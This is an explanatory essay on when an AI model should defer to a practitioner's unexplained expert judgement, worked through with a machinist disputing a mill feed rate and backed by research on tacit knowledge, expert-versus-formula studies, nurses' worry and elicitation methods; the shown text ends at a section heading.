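# When an AI assistant should defer to a practitioner's tacit knowledge

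## Tacit knowledge and the question of deference

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses successfully but cannot fully state. Nurses, machinists and farmers rely on it every day. It becomes a practical problem when a computer program advises them, because an experienced person may object to the program's recommendation without giving a reason the program can check. Deference here means acting on that person's judgement, or moving towards it, because it is theirs, without having checked the reasons behind it.

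Suppose a machine shop is cutting steel brackets on a computer-controlled mill, and an AI assistant recommends the feed rate, the speed at which the metal advances past the rotating cutter. The cutter has four teeth and turns 3,200 times a minute. The assistant's cutting tables allow each tooth a bite of 0.05 mm, so the feed rate is 3,200 × 4 × 0.05 = 640 mm a minute. A machinist with twenty years in the trade listens to the first bracket being cut, says it sounds wrong, and wants 480 mm a minute instead. When the assistant asks why, the machinist can only repeat that it sounds wrong.

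The cutter travels 3,200 mm over each bracket, so the slower feed adds 100 seconds to a five-minute cut. On one bracket, that delay is trivial compared with a broken cutter, but over a batch of 300 it adds up to more than eight hours of machine time. An assistant that always defers can lose those hours, while one that always insists on the faster feed risks dismissing a machinist who may be hearing a real fault. The machinist can also turn the feed down using a dial that mills of this type have, called the feed override. "Override" is also the general word for a practitioner's decision to depart from a recommendation.

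### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains how this happens by distinguishing focal awareness of the thing a person attends to from subsidiary awareness of the particulars the person relies on while attending to it. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular corrections. The cyclist knows how to make them but may not know what they are, or may believe a wrong theory about them. Turning attention to the particulars disrupts the performance, so a skilled person cannot simply look inward and describe them. Polanyi's medical examples include percussion, which is similar to the machinist's listening. A doctor taps the patient's body and judges by touch and sound together.

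A person's stated reason can therefore be wrong while their knowledge is sound. Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects learned to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, yet named the wrong ones when asked. If the machinist blames the temperature of the steel and the assistant shows that the temperature is fine, the assistant has refuted the explanation, but the machinist's objection may still be right.

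Other people can find out some of what a practitioner knows but cannot tell. Researchers can film skilled work and pick out some of the movements that make it up. Polanyi granted this but held that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every fragment must still discover the knack of putting them together.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). He distinguished knowing facts from knowing how to do something, which is an ability, and argued that no number of facts amounts to an ability. A clever chess player could tell a weak opponent every rule and maxim there is, and the opponent could memorise them all and still play badly by failing to see which maxim fits the position. Another maxim about when to apply the others would not help, because the opponent would have to apply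 that one too, and so on without end. On this view, experts show what they know by doing it well. Ryle still thought it was always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed.

Philosophers still argue about the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Snowdon's later address, which shares Ryle's title *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether these are two types of knowledge. The assistant faces the same difficulty either way, because the machinist can't give a reason while the cutter is turning. Ryle's account does hint that the evidence of skill is in performance. If so, whether practitioners can explain a skill fluently is only weak evidence of whether they have it.

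### Three obstacles to telling

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argued in the 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three kinds of knowledge, which differ in what prevents people from putting them into words. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a response to two reviewers of the book, Collins treats one of these, relational tacit knowledge, as the key to distinguishing the three.

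Relational tacit knowledge goes untold because nobody asked about it or nobody realised that it mattered. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe an early type of gas laser that many scientists could not get to work. Those who built it from circuit diagrams stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it, and the laser failed. Others spent time with a group that had a working laser and copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the top electrode. This kept one lead short, which turned out to be essential in a device that works by fast high-voltage pulses. People could follow the practice before they understood it, and the explanation appeared in the literature later. Similarly, a machine shop might always put an extra clamp on one fixture, and newcomers might copy this for years before someone works out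 that the part vibrates without it.

Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. A nurse feeling for a vein judges by a springiness under the fingertip that is hard to convey very well in words. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes as the community does. A farmer who shares an irrigation channel knows how much water a decent neighbour takes in a dry year, which depends on whose crop is failing and what happened last summer.

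Of these, only relational knowledge is something a practitioner could in principle tell an assistant in words. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, summarise Collins's verdicts: relational knowledge can become explicit, a machine could reproduce somatic knowledge, and collective knowledge will stay tacit for the foreseeable future. For somatic knowledge, then, an assistant with a good enough sensor and enough recorded cases does not need the nurse's description. An essay in Communications of the ACM notes that nobody could write down how to recognise a face, and that machines learned to do it once labelled examples became plentiful. Even when tacit knowledge can be put into words, the expert is not always the best one to do it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a language model that put teachers' tacit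 knowledge into more useful words than the experts had.

The machinist's objection probably combines different kinds of tacit knowledge. Hearing the note takes a trained ear, but it is shop lore that this particular mill howls when its bearings are warm, and a colleague could pass that on in one sentence.

### What a language model may already have

An assistant built on a language model may have learned unstated rules of its own from its training text. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. On his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when nobody can read the rule off the system directly, but some internal structure corresponding to the rule causes its behaviour. Davies doubted that neural networks could have such knowledge, because they represent the same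 word slightly differently in every context. Budding replies that similar meanings only need to have nearby representations, provided that the network then processes them through a shared mechanism.

Researchers can test for a shared mechanism by intervening on the model. If a model answers many differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower through one internal structure, altering that structure should change all of those answers and no others. If it had memorised each answer separately, each edit would change only one. Kevin Meng and colleagues made such edits to GPT-J, an early language model. When they changed a stored fact, such as the city the tower stands in, the model's answers to paraphrased questions mostly changed to match, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. In a later replication, edits elsewhere in the network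 worked about as well, so Meng's tracing method may not have located the mechanism.

Chuma and colleagues present Collins and Thorne as replying to this argument, although Collins and Thorne do not discuss Budding and use "tacit knowledge" in Collins's sense. Collins and Thorne take their evidence from gravitational-wave physics. Collins sent a small group of specialists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard type of detector. One specialist praised it as professionally done, but they all chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and the style seemed off to them. Collins and Thorne argue that specialists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking within a closed group, whereas language models learn from writing and take no part in those conversations.

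Both sides can be right, since they mean different things by the same term. A model may contain structures that work like unstated rules and still lack knowledge that people share only in speech. Collins and Thorne go too far when they add that language models fail on any question that the written record doesn't discuss. Chuma and colleagues note that in July 2026 mathematicians learned of a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open question about polynomial maps, that came from work with an AI model. Only the narrower claim bears on deference. An assistant cannot learn by reasoning from text how this cutter sounds in this bracket, or what the older workers tell each other about the mill. Both are private information, meaning anything relevant that the practitioner has and the assistant lacks, whether or not the practitioner could state it. Information can stop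 being private, as when the shop installs a microphone and the assistant has the sound too, although it might still not know how to interpret it.

### What else an unexplained objection could be

When a machinist objects without giving a reason, the objection may rest on an ordinary fact they haven't mentioned rather than on tacit knowledge. For example, the cutter may be a resharpened one fitted that morning, and the machinist may not realize that the assistant is assuming a new one. This information is private but not tacit, and the assistant could learn it by asking.

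The machinist's objection may also come from habit. Ryle distinguished drill, which produces routines a person can perform without thinking, from training, which teaches a person to judge their own performance. Suppose the shop's previous mill shook at anything above 480 and the machinist has used 480 ever since. The machinist would then give the same number for a sharp cutter and a dull one, whereas a skilled objection varies with the circumstances. An assistant could notice the difference over several jobs, but is unlikely to notice it in one.

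Bias is harder to tell apart from skill, because it also responds to circumstances. A machinist whose cutter shattered last month may think every loud cut is dangerous, and would feel as sure as when they judge the sound correctly. Since confidence doesn't distinguish bias from skill, it might help to look at the machinist's results over many cuts, or at whether they have had the regular conditions and prompt feedback in which reliable intuition develops.

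The machinist may instead have a different goal. They may agree that 640 is safe for the bracket but prefer 480 because tomorrow's job needs the same cutter in good condition. In that case there is no disagreement about the facts of the cut, and an assistant that treated the objection as human error would have misunderstood it.

Several of these can be present at once. The machinist is also making two claims, that something is wrong and that a slower feed will fix it. The machinist could be hearing a real problem, but the right fix might be to change the spindle speed or the depth of the cut.

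### How a calculated optimum goes wrong

The assistant's optimum is the action that scores best under the assistant's own data, model and objective. In symbols,

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_M[\,U(a) \mid D\,]$$

where $D$ is the data the assistant has, $M$ is its model of how actions lead to results, $U$ is the objective that scores those results, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest expected score. The arithmetic can be perfect and $a^*$ can still be a bad action, because any of the three ingredients may be at fault.

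A missing input is a gap in $D$, such as when the assistant does not know that the cutter is dull. Once someone tells it, the assistant can recalculate and no longer has a reason to defer.

A faulty model is worse, because more data of the same kind may not expose it. The assistant may have the exact dimensions of the bracket but treat it as rigid when its thin wall bends under the cutter. The assistant's confidence is a poor guide because it comes from the same faulty model. The essay in Communications of the ACM mentions that surgical markings on the skin beside benign moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. A clinician could have judged the same picture correctly without any extra information.

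The objective can also leave something out. Collins and Thorne illustrate this with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three boxes, of which one holds a car and two hold goats. The host opens another box to show a goat, and switching to the remaining closed box then doubles the contestant's chance of getting the car. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne set the same game among the survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 language models they tested recommended switching. The ten people whose answers they kept all raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car. The models had the probabilities right but maximised the chance of a prize that the survivors might not want. Those models are now old and the human group was tiny, so the result illustrates a type of error but doesn't measure how current systems perform. Collins and Thorne also discarded four human replies.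 They rejected one of these, "No don't change", because it came without an explanation, although it is the correct answer for someone who wants a goat and must choose between the two closed boxes.

A machinist's tacit knowledge of the cut can make up for a missing input or a faulty model. If the objective is wrong instead, better knowledge of the cut will not settle the disagreement, and the assistant may have reason to be unsure of the objective.

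### Four responses

Full deference means running the job at 480. Partial weighting means treating the objection as evidence of limited strength and moving part of the way, perhaps to 560. Moving part of the way is sensible for a feed rate, where intermediate values are also reasonable, but not for every decision. If the two disagreed about which of two spindle speeds avoids vibration, the speed halfway between might be worse than either, and the assistant would do better to pick one speed based on how likely each of them is to be right.

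An assistant can try to make deference unnecessary by asking questions that bring out what the practitioner knows. Useful questions do not require the practitioner to have a theory. For example, a machinist can say whether a noise starts as soon as the cutter enters the metal or only along the thin wall, without knowing what causes it. However, a nurse with a deteriorating patient may not have time to answer questions.

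The assistant can also state its disagreement and leave the decision to the practitioner. It says that, by its calculation, 640 is still the better setting, explains why, and adds that 480 would take 100 seconds longer per bracket. The machinist then sets the dial. This is more honest than feigning agreement, and it gives them both a prediction to compare with what happens. It also separates the question of who is more likely to be right from the question of who is entitled to decide. A machinist who is responsible for the mill may be entitled to choose 480 even when 640 is more likely to be the better choice.

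Calibrated deference means deferring as often and as far as the other party's judgement deserves on the evidence available at the time. A later review of the decision should therefore rely on that evidence. If the assistant had good grounds for deferring and the slower feed later proves unnecessary, the shop has lost some machine time, but the assistant did not misjudge how much deference the objection deserved.

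## When unexplained expert judgement is reliable

To decide how much to defer to a practitioner's objection, an assistant needs some idea of how often similar objections turn out to be right. Psychologists have studied expert judgement since the 1950s, and two groups reached conclusions that look incompatible. One group compared experts with simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. The other studied experts at work and found people making fast, accurate decisions they could not explain.

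### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as academic success or violent behaviour. The rules were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

William Grove and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2000, covering 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas did better in 63 of these studies and the experts in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference. Grove and colleagues found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. This margin is modest, and the experts matched the formulas in nearly half the studies, so the result doesn't mean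 that the experts knew little. But following the formula would rarely have been less accurate than relying on the experts.

Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements, copying the weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and then compared the two on new cases. The models almost always did better than the clinicians they copied. Each model was built only from the clinician's judgements, so its advantage came from weighing the scales the same way every time, whereas a clinician who sees the same profile twice may reach different conclusions.

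In 1979, Robyn Dawes showed that, in the data he examined, even rules that gave every relevant cue equal weight predicted better than experts did. He concluded that people are good at choosing which cues to look at but poor at combining them. If so, an assistant might do well to take a practitioner's observations seriously even when it doubts their overall verdict.

### Experts who recognise the situation

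Gary Klein's research began with fire commanders, who have no time to list their options. In 1986 Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco found that commanders usually thought of only one plan, though the researchers had expected them to choose between two. The commanders recognised the type of fire, imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind, and went ahead if it seemed likely to work. If the plan had a flaw, they adjusted it or, if they could not easily do so, turned to the next most plausible plan. Over more than ten years of real and imagined fires, they had learned patterns for judging how flames would spread or whether a house was about to collapse.

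A 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter found that nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not describe how. Researchers later traced the judgement to particular cues. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so nurses who reasoned from adult patients would have misread them.

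Neither study compared the experts with a formula. Klein's tradition usually identifies experts by their reputation among colleagues, so a fire captain counts as an expert if colleagues believe a fire would have spread less under that captain. Kahneman and Klein note that this standard is less demanding than Meehl's, since an experienced clinician can be better than a novice and still worse than a formula. Klein's evidence is therefore compatible with Meehl's. The commanders' skill may be real, but interviews with them cannot show whether a program given good information would have chosen better.

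### Regular cues, practice and feedback

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed. He and Klein expected to disagree on many points, but after several years they found that they agreed on most of them. Both accept Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind stored information, which supplies the answer. Such intuition can be skilled only if the environment contains cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

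A building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs of it, so an experienced fire commander's unease about a floor deserves attention. Share prices give no comparable public signs that they are about to rise, because traders would already have acted on them. Expert judgement is also unreliable in long-range political forecasting, where Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. An environment can still be regular when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players don't know which card comes next, but good players learn to recognise favourable bets.

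Even in a regular environment, people lack skill at tasks they have had no chance to master. In 1992 James Shanteau sorted occupations by whether researchers had found expertise in them. Livestock judges, grain inspectors and test pilots did well, while stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. The assistant should therefore consider the task rather than the job title. A machinist with twenty years in the trade may be excellent at judging how a cutter sounds but no better than anyone else at predicting which apprentices will do well.

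People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands in between, and so spread the disease and confirmed the hunches. A machinist who overrides the assistant can have a milder version of this problem. If the machinist slows the feed to 480 and the cutter survives, the decision looks right, but the cutter might have survived at 640 too. A machinist who slows down at every suspicious sound never finds out which sounds were harmless.

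An expert's confidence doesn't indicate that either condition holds. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling of certainty persisted even after he learned this. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends more on whether the information is consistent than on whether it is good. Several weak signs that agree can feel convincing even if they all have the same cause. However, Kahneman and Klein say that people whose mistakes have prompt and obvious consequences, such as engineers and weather forecasters, seem to know the limits of their competence. This is an impression rather than a measured result, but it gives an assistant slightly more reason to listen to a machinist about steel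 if the machinist sometimes admits "I can't tell with this alloy".

Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to outperform even skilled people where cues are weak, because people overlook weak cues or use them inconsistently. They think this explains most of what Grove and colleagues found. They also expect algorithms to do better where events are almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention sometimes lapses. Experts are most likely to outperform an algorithm where there are strong cues that nobody has given it.

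### Broken legs

Meehl himself described a case in which anyone should overrule a good formula. Suppose a formula gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but their effect on cinema-going is obvious. A machinist who notices a crack in the cutter has the same kind of reason to overrule a formula.

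Experts tend to override formulas too often. In 1989 Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed research in which clinicians received a formula's prediction and could depart from it. The clinicians generally did worse than if they had always followed the formula, because they found too many exceptions. Almost every case has something unusual about it, and an expert can usually think of a reason why it matters, but few of those reasons are good enough to justify overriding the formula. This research doesn't settle whether overrides help in other trades, and companies that have measured their employees' overrides have found both helpful and harmful ones.

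When the formula is already good, even a perceptive expert can make the results worse. Suppose the assistant's feed rate is right for 900 of 1,000 jobs and too fast for the other 100, and that slowing down would fix those 100. The machinist objects to 60 of the 100 bad jobs and 90 of the 900 good ones, and so is six times as likely to object when the rate is wrong. But a shop that followed every objection would fix 60 jobs and needlessly slow down 90, leaving 870 correct settings instead of 900.

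More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the formula is right, $s$ the share of its mistakes that the expert objects to, and $f$ the share of its correct answers that the expert objects to. Following every objection improves accuracy only if

$$s(1-p) > fp, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{s}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The ratio $s/f$ is the likelihood ratio of an objection. In the example it is 6, but it would have to exceed 9 for following the machinist's objections to reduce errors. If the assistant were right only 80% of the time, the threshold would be 4, and following the same machinist would reduce errors. An expert's objections can therefore stop being worth following when the assistant improves, even if the expert is as skilled as before. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. A shop might accept running 90 jobs too slowly to save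 60 cutters.

### Nurses' worry

Ward nurses should meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions quite well. They spend hours with the same patients, illness often has early signs, and nurses who suspect that a patient is getting worse can often find out within a day or so whether they were right. Many hospitals let nurses call an emergency team on worry alone. At one hospital cited in *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), worry or concern, rather than a measured sign, prompted nearly 25% of these calls.

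Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, measured how well nurses' worry predicts trouble. Nurses in four units at the Mayo Clinic scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and updated the score if it changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse believed the patient was deteriorating. The data cover 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one nursing shift). The 169 outcome events were 86 emergency-team calls, 76 transfers to intensive care and 7 calls for resuscitation.

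The worry scores predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours with an area under the curve of 0.964, or 0.92 when the researchers grouped the five levels into three. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who is transferred in that time has a higher score than one who is not, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The likelihood ratio was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a score of 4 alone.

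These ratios are large, but transfers to intensive care were rare. A patient's risk of needing one was 0.15% on an average day, 2.6% after a worry score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a 4. Some patients may have avoided a transfer because the nurse's worry brought help. Even so, a hospital that immediately transferred every patient with a score of 4 would fill its intensive care beds with people who did not need them. Sending a doctor to the bedside takes far fewer resources, and a 5.8% risk easily justifies it, so the same worry can deserve deference about sending a doctor but not about transferring the patient.

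Transfer is also a narrow test of whether a nurse was right. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined the 492 cases in which nurses had identified a potential deterioration, and at least two of them confirmed it in 380 cases, or 77%. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right in 68% of their cases and the others in 79%, as one would expect of a skill learned by practice. The reviewers looked only at cases that nurses had flagged, so the 77% does not measure how much deterioration the nurses missed. The Mayo Clinic selects and trains its nurses carefully, so the figure might be lower elsewhere.

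It is harder to tell how much of this accuracy comes from tacit knowledge. The nurses could see the vital signs, so some of their worry may have rested on reasons they could state, such as a racing pulse. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that at least some of the accuracy comes from recognising patterns, because worry predicted better than most published early warning scores, which hospitals calculate largely from vital signs. However, the accuracy figures for those scores come from other studies of different patients. A better test would use the same patients to compare predictions from vital signs alone with predictions from vital signs and worry together. Worry may also have helped cause the outcomes it predicted, since a worried nurse calls a doctor, who may then arrange the transfer.

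In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) looked for the signs behind nurses' worry. They reduced 170 descriptions from 18 studies to 37 signs and symptoms, which they grouped under ten indicators. Most are things a nurse could report if asked, such as noisy breathing, clammy skin, restlessness, new pain or a stalled recovery. Another indicator is knowing that something is wrong without being able to say why, which appeared in 11 of the 18 studies but in none of the five that analysed emergency calls. Records of why a nurse called may leave out gut feelings, in which case an assistant that learned about nursing from hospital records would seldom encounter them.

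In seven of the studies, nurses were worried before the vital signs got worse. In those cases, a nurse would know something that an assistant reading the monitors does not. Most of this evidence is retrospective, which weakens it, because a nurse is more likely to remember a worry that came true than one that did not.

Byrne and colleagues analysed 22 articles and concluded that nurses' worry depends on knowing the particular patient, which gives them a baseline for noticing change. Even a nurse with twenty years' practice lacks that baseline for a patient they met ten minutes ago. The cues may also work better for some patients than for others. Haegdorens and colleagues turned nurses' intuition into a scale that includes changes in skin colour. Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024) object in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* that such changes are difficult to observe in Black patients.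 They still recommend using nurses' intuition together with vital signs, because a patient can have a heart attack without their vital signs reaching the usual alarm score.

### What the seaweed farmers had not noticed

Seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Bali also seem well placed to develop skill. People have farmed seaweed there since the 1980s, and a crop takes only 35 to 40 days, so a farmer who plants continuously sees the results of about nine or ten crops a year. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pods and plant them at intervals along the ocean floor. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) found that they paid no attention to pod size. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Farmer Decision-Making and Technology Experimentation in Indonesia*, 86% of the farmers sampled could not give the pod size they used or the size they thought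 best.

Experimental trials indicated that the farmers were particularly far from the best choice on pod size. The trials are the stronger evidence because a farmer might still cut pods to a good size by feel. The farmers had no tacit knowledge of pod size that an assistant would have needed to defer to.

Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which people learn only about what they choose to notice. A yield depends on many decisions about inputs and timing, and nobody can keep track of them all. A farmer who starts out believing that pod size is unimportant will not watch it, and so can go through any number of harvests without learning that larger or smaller pods do better. Farmers who were given access to the trial data changed what they did only after the researchers showed them summaries that pointed out the relationship between pod size and yield. An assistant that disagrees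 with a farmer may therefore be more persuasive with a short comparison of yields than with a spreadsheet.

Kahneman and Klein wrote that people will find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback. The seaweed farmers are evidence against this. A fair reply is that a harvest is feedback on all of a farmer's choices at once, so the farmers never had clear feedback on pod size. But this makes the principle harder to use, because an assistant cannot infer from long experience and visible results that a practitioner has learned about the setting in dispute. It also needs to know whether the practitioner has varied that setting and watched what happened. A farmer's objection to a new pod size might deserve little weight even if the farmer is excellent at judging whether the seaweed is healthy.

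### Losing a skill to the assistant

Using an assistant can also take away the practice people need to maintain a skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who search the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI tools for detecting adenomas. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after, covering 1,443 patients in total.

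The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% after it. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the true fall could be small. The association with AI exposure remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

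Because the study compared two periods, anything else that changed at the centres between them could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged this kind of caution in comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Three months is also a short time to lose an ability. The doctors may have kept it but searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI pointing things out. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, treats that study's results as a reassuring sign that doctors who work with AI keep learning.

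A practitioner's past record may no longer reflect what they can do once they have come to rely on an AI assistant, though it's too early to say that AI generally erodes expertise. Suppose a machinist set feeds by ear for twenty years, then accepted the assistant's settings for the last two. The earlier results are still relevant, but they may overstate how well the machinist can now judge a cut unaided. The assistant will also have fewer recent unaided decisions to assess.

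### Questions an assistant could ask

Asking the machinist "How sure are you?" would tell the assistant very little. It should first ask itself whether anyone could predict the outcome from what the machinist can see, hear or feel. For a cutter in steel the answer is probably yes, since a failing cut often changes the sound. It could then put some short questions to the machinist:

- Have you heard this sound before, and was it on this mill and this material?
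- What happened the times you left the feed alone?
- How quickly did you find out whether you had been right?
- Have you tried other feed rates on parts like this one?
- Is there anything different about today's job?
- Do you usually set the feed yourself, or do you take the recommended one?

Asking about today's job lets the machinist mention an unusual circumstance that the assistant's recommendation doesn't account for, such as a resharpened cutter. Asking about other feed rates might show that the machinist uses 480 only out of habit. The machinist answers from memory, and people tend to remember the hunches that came true, so the assistant should check the answers against the shop's records of broken cutters and feed overrides where it can.

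Suppose the machinist has heard this sound on twelve similar jobs, left the feed alone on six of them, and broken a cutter on three of those six. The assistant then has good grounds to slow down, even though nobody has said what is wrong. If the machinist instead slowed down all twelve times and never broke a cutter, those jobs provide almost no evidence about whether 640 would have been safe.

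## Drawing out what experts cannot say

An assistant need not defer to a reason it can check, so it matters how much of an expert's knowledge other people can put into words. Engineers faced this problem decades ago when they built expert systems, programs that followed a specialist's rules. In *LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators*, Kernan Freire (2025) recounts how "knowledge engineers" questioned specialists and formalised their strategies. The systems often failed because good rules were hard to create and keep up to date.

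Elicitation means getting experts to reveal what they know. Researchers can question experts, watch them work, or study records of their past decisions.

### Asking about one case

In a think-aloud session, an expert says whatever comes to mind while doing a task. The researcher usually lets the expert practise on something easy first, then says little except "keep talking" when the expert goes quiet. The researcher tries not to ask for reasons, because having to justify each step can change how people work or tempt them to invent an explanation. Afterwards, the researcher transcribes the recording and sorts the remarks into what the expert noticed, wanted and chose.

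Asking an expert to talk through a task while doing it captures what the expert is attending to. If Polanyi was right, it will miss many particulars that the expert relies on without attending to them. It is also impractical when talking interferes with the work, as it would for a nurse resuscitating a baby.

The critical decision method avoids the second problem by asking about a past incident. Klein and colleagues developed it in their research on fire commanders and other experts who work under time pressure. It belongs to a family of techniques called cognitive task analysis, which describe the cues and judgements behind skilled work as well as the visible actions. The interviewer and the expert go through one incident several times:

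1. The expert picks a real incident in which their skill made a difference and tells the story without interruption.
2. The interviewer retells it, the expert corrects any mistakes, and they put the events on a timeline.
3. They mark each point where the expert's view of the situation changed or where the expert could have acted differently.
4. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, heard or felt, what they expected to happen next, and what else they considered doing.
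5. The interviewer changes details of the story, asking what the expert would have done if a certain sign had been missing, or what a beginner would have overlooked.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used this method with the neonatal nurses who recognised infections early but could not say how. When asked about particular babies, the nurses described specific cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. Remembering one baby is easier than stating a rule for all of them. A nurse with no theory of infection may still remember that a certain baby changed colour over a shift and became harder to wake.

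Nurses may recall cues that they did not use when making a judgement. By the time of the interview, they know which babies were infected and may remember signs that fit the outcome. Researchers can test whether a recalled cue predicts infection in other babies. If it does, doctors and AI assistants can use it, whether or not it influenced the original judgement.

Even willing experts leave out a great deal when they teach. For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Sullivan and colleagues filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared each lesson with a full list of steps drawn from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. In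 the interviews, questioning raised the share of steps the experts described from 44% to 66%.

Three experts and one operation are too few to estimate a general rate of omission. The true rate could also be higher, since the list contained only steps that at least one surgeon had put into words. But the list was more complete than any one surgeon's account, so an assistant that learns little from one machinist might learn more by asking a second.

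An assistant has no time for a long interview while the cutter is turning, but it could use the last step and ask what the cut would have to sound like for the machinist to leave the feed at 640. To answer, the machinist only has to compare this cut with ones they have heard before.

### Watching machinists work

Ojeda-Ramirez, Yong and colleagues adapted these methods to machine shops in *Qualitative Eliciting of Tacit Knowledge in Machinists*. They interviewed a shop manager with more than twenty years' experience in manufacturing and a doctoral student with five. Talking while cutting could be dangerous, so their protocol has machinists think aloud straight after a task or while watching a video of themselves doing it. The machinists describe each step, the decision behind it, and what they saw, heard or felt at the time. The researcher also watches how they handle the machine and the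 workpiece, then asks twelve more questions.

One machinist said that machinists usually judge a cut by sound or sight, and that sight is harder because coolant or the machine's enclosure often hides the cutter. So the machinist in the running example could plausibly hear something that nobody can see. Another remark in the interviews was "I can program anything to make a shape", followed by the worry that the cut might destroy the tool. The interviews mostly revealed which senses machinists rely on, and did not produce a description of a bad sound that an assistant could use to recognise one.

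*Investigating the differences in human behavior between conventional machining and CNC machining* (Jarosz, Chen and Liu, 2023) reports observations of one student machinist with three years' experience. Before any cutting, the student studied a drawing of the part while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The student looked mostly at a deep pocket in the part, then asked to make it 0.1 inches shallower because the wall beside it would be too thin and the pocket would be hard to machine. Observation and questioning agreed, and an engineer could check the student's reasons.

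The student then made four copies of the part on a manual mill and four on a computer-controlled one, with a camera on the student's head and another on a tripod. Comparing the recordings showed that, on the manual mill, 46% of the operations were new in the second part, 14% in the third and 50% in the fourth. The student gave clear reasons for these changes, such as correcting a wrong dimension or saving time by repositioning the part less often.

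On the computer-controlled mill, the sequence of operations changed only once, but the student also adjusted the feed rate for some cuts. In the interview, the student said they made these adjustments by ear, when the chip load (the bite each tooth takes) seemed wrong. That is the same kind of judgement as the machinist's "it sounds wrong". The study did not analyse the feed changes, so nobody knows whether they improved the cut. A shop that recorded the sound along with each adjustment could find out which sounds lead machinists to slow down, and whether slowing down helps.

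### Why workers may keep knowledge to themselves

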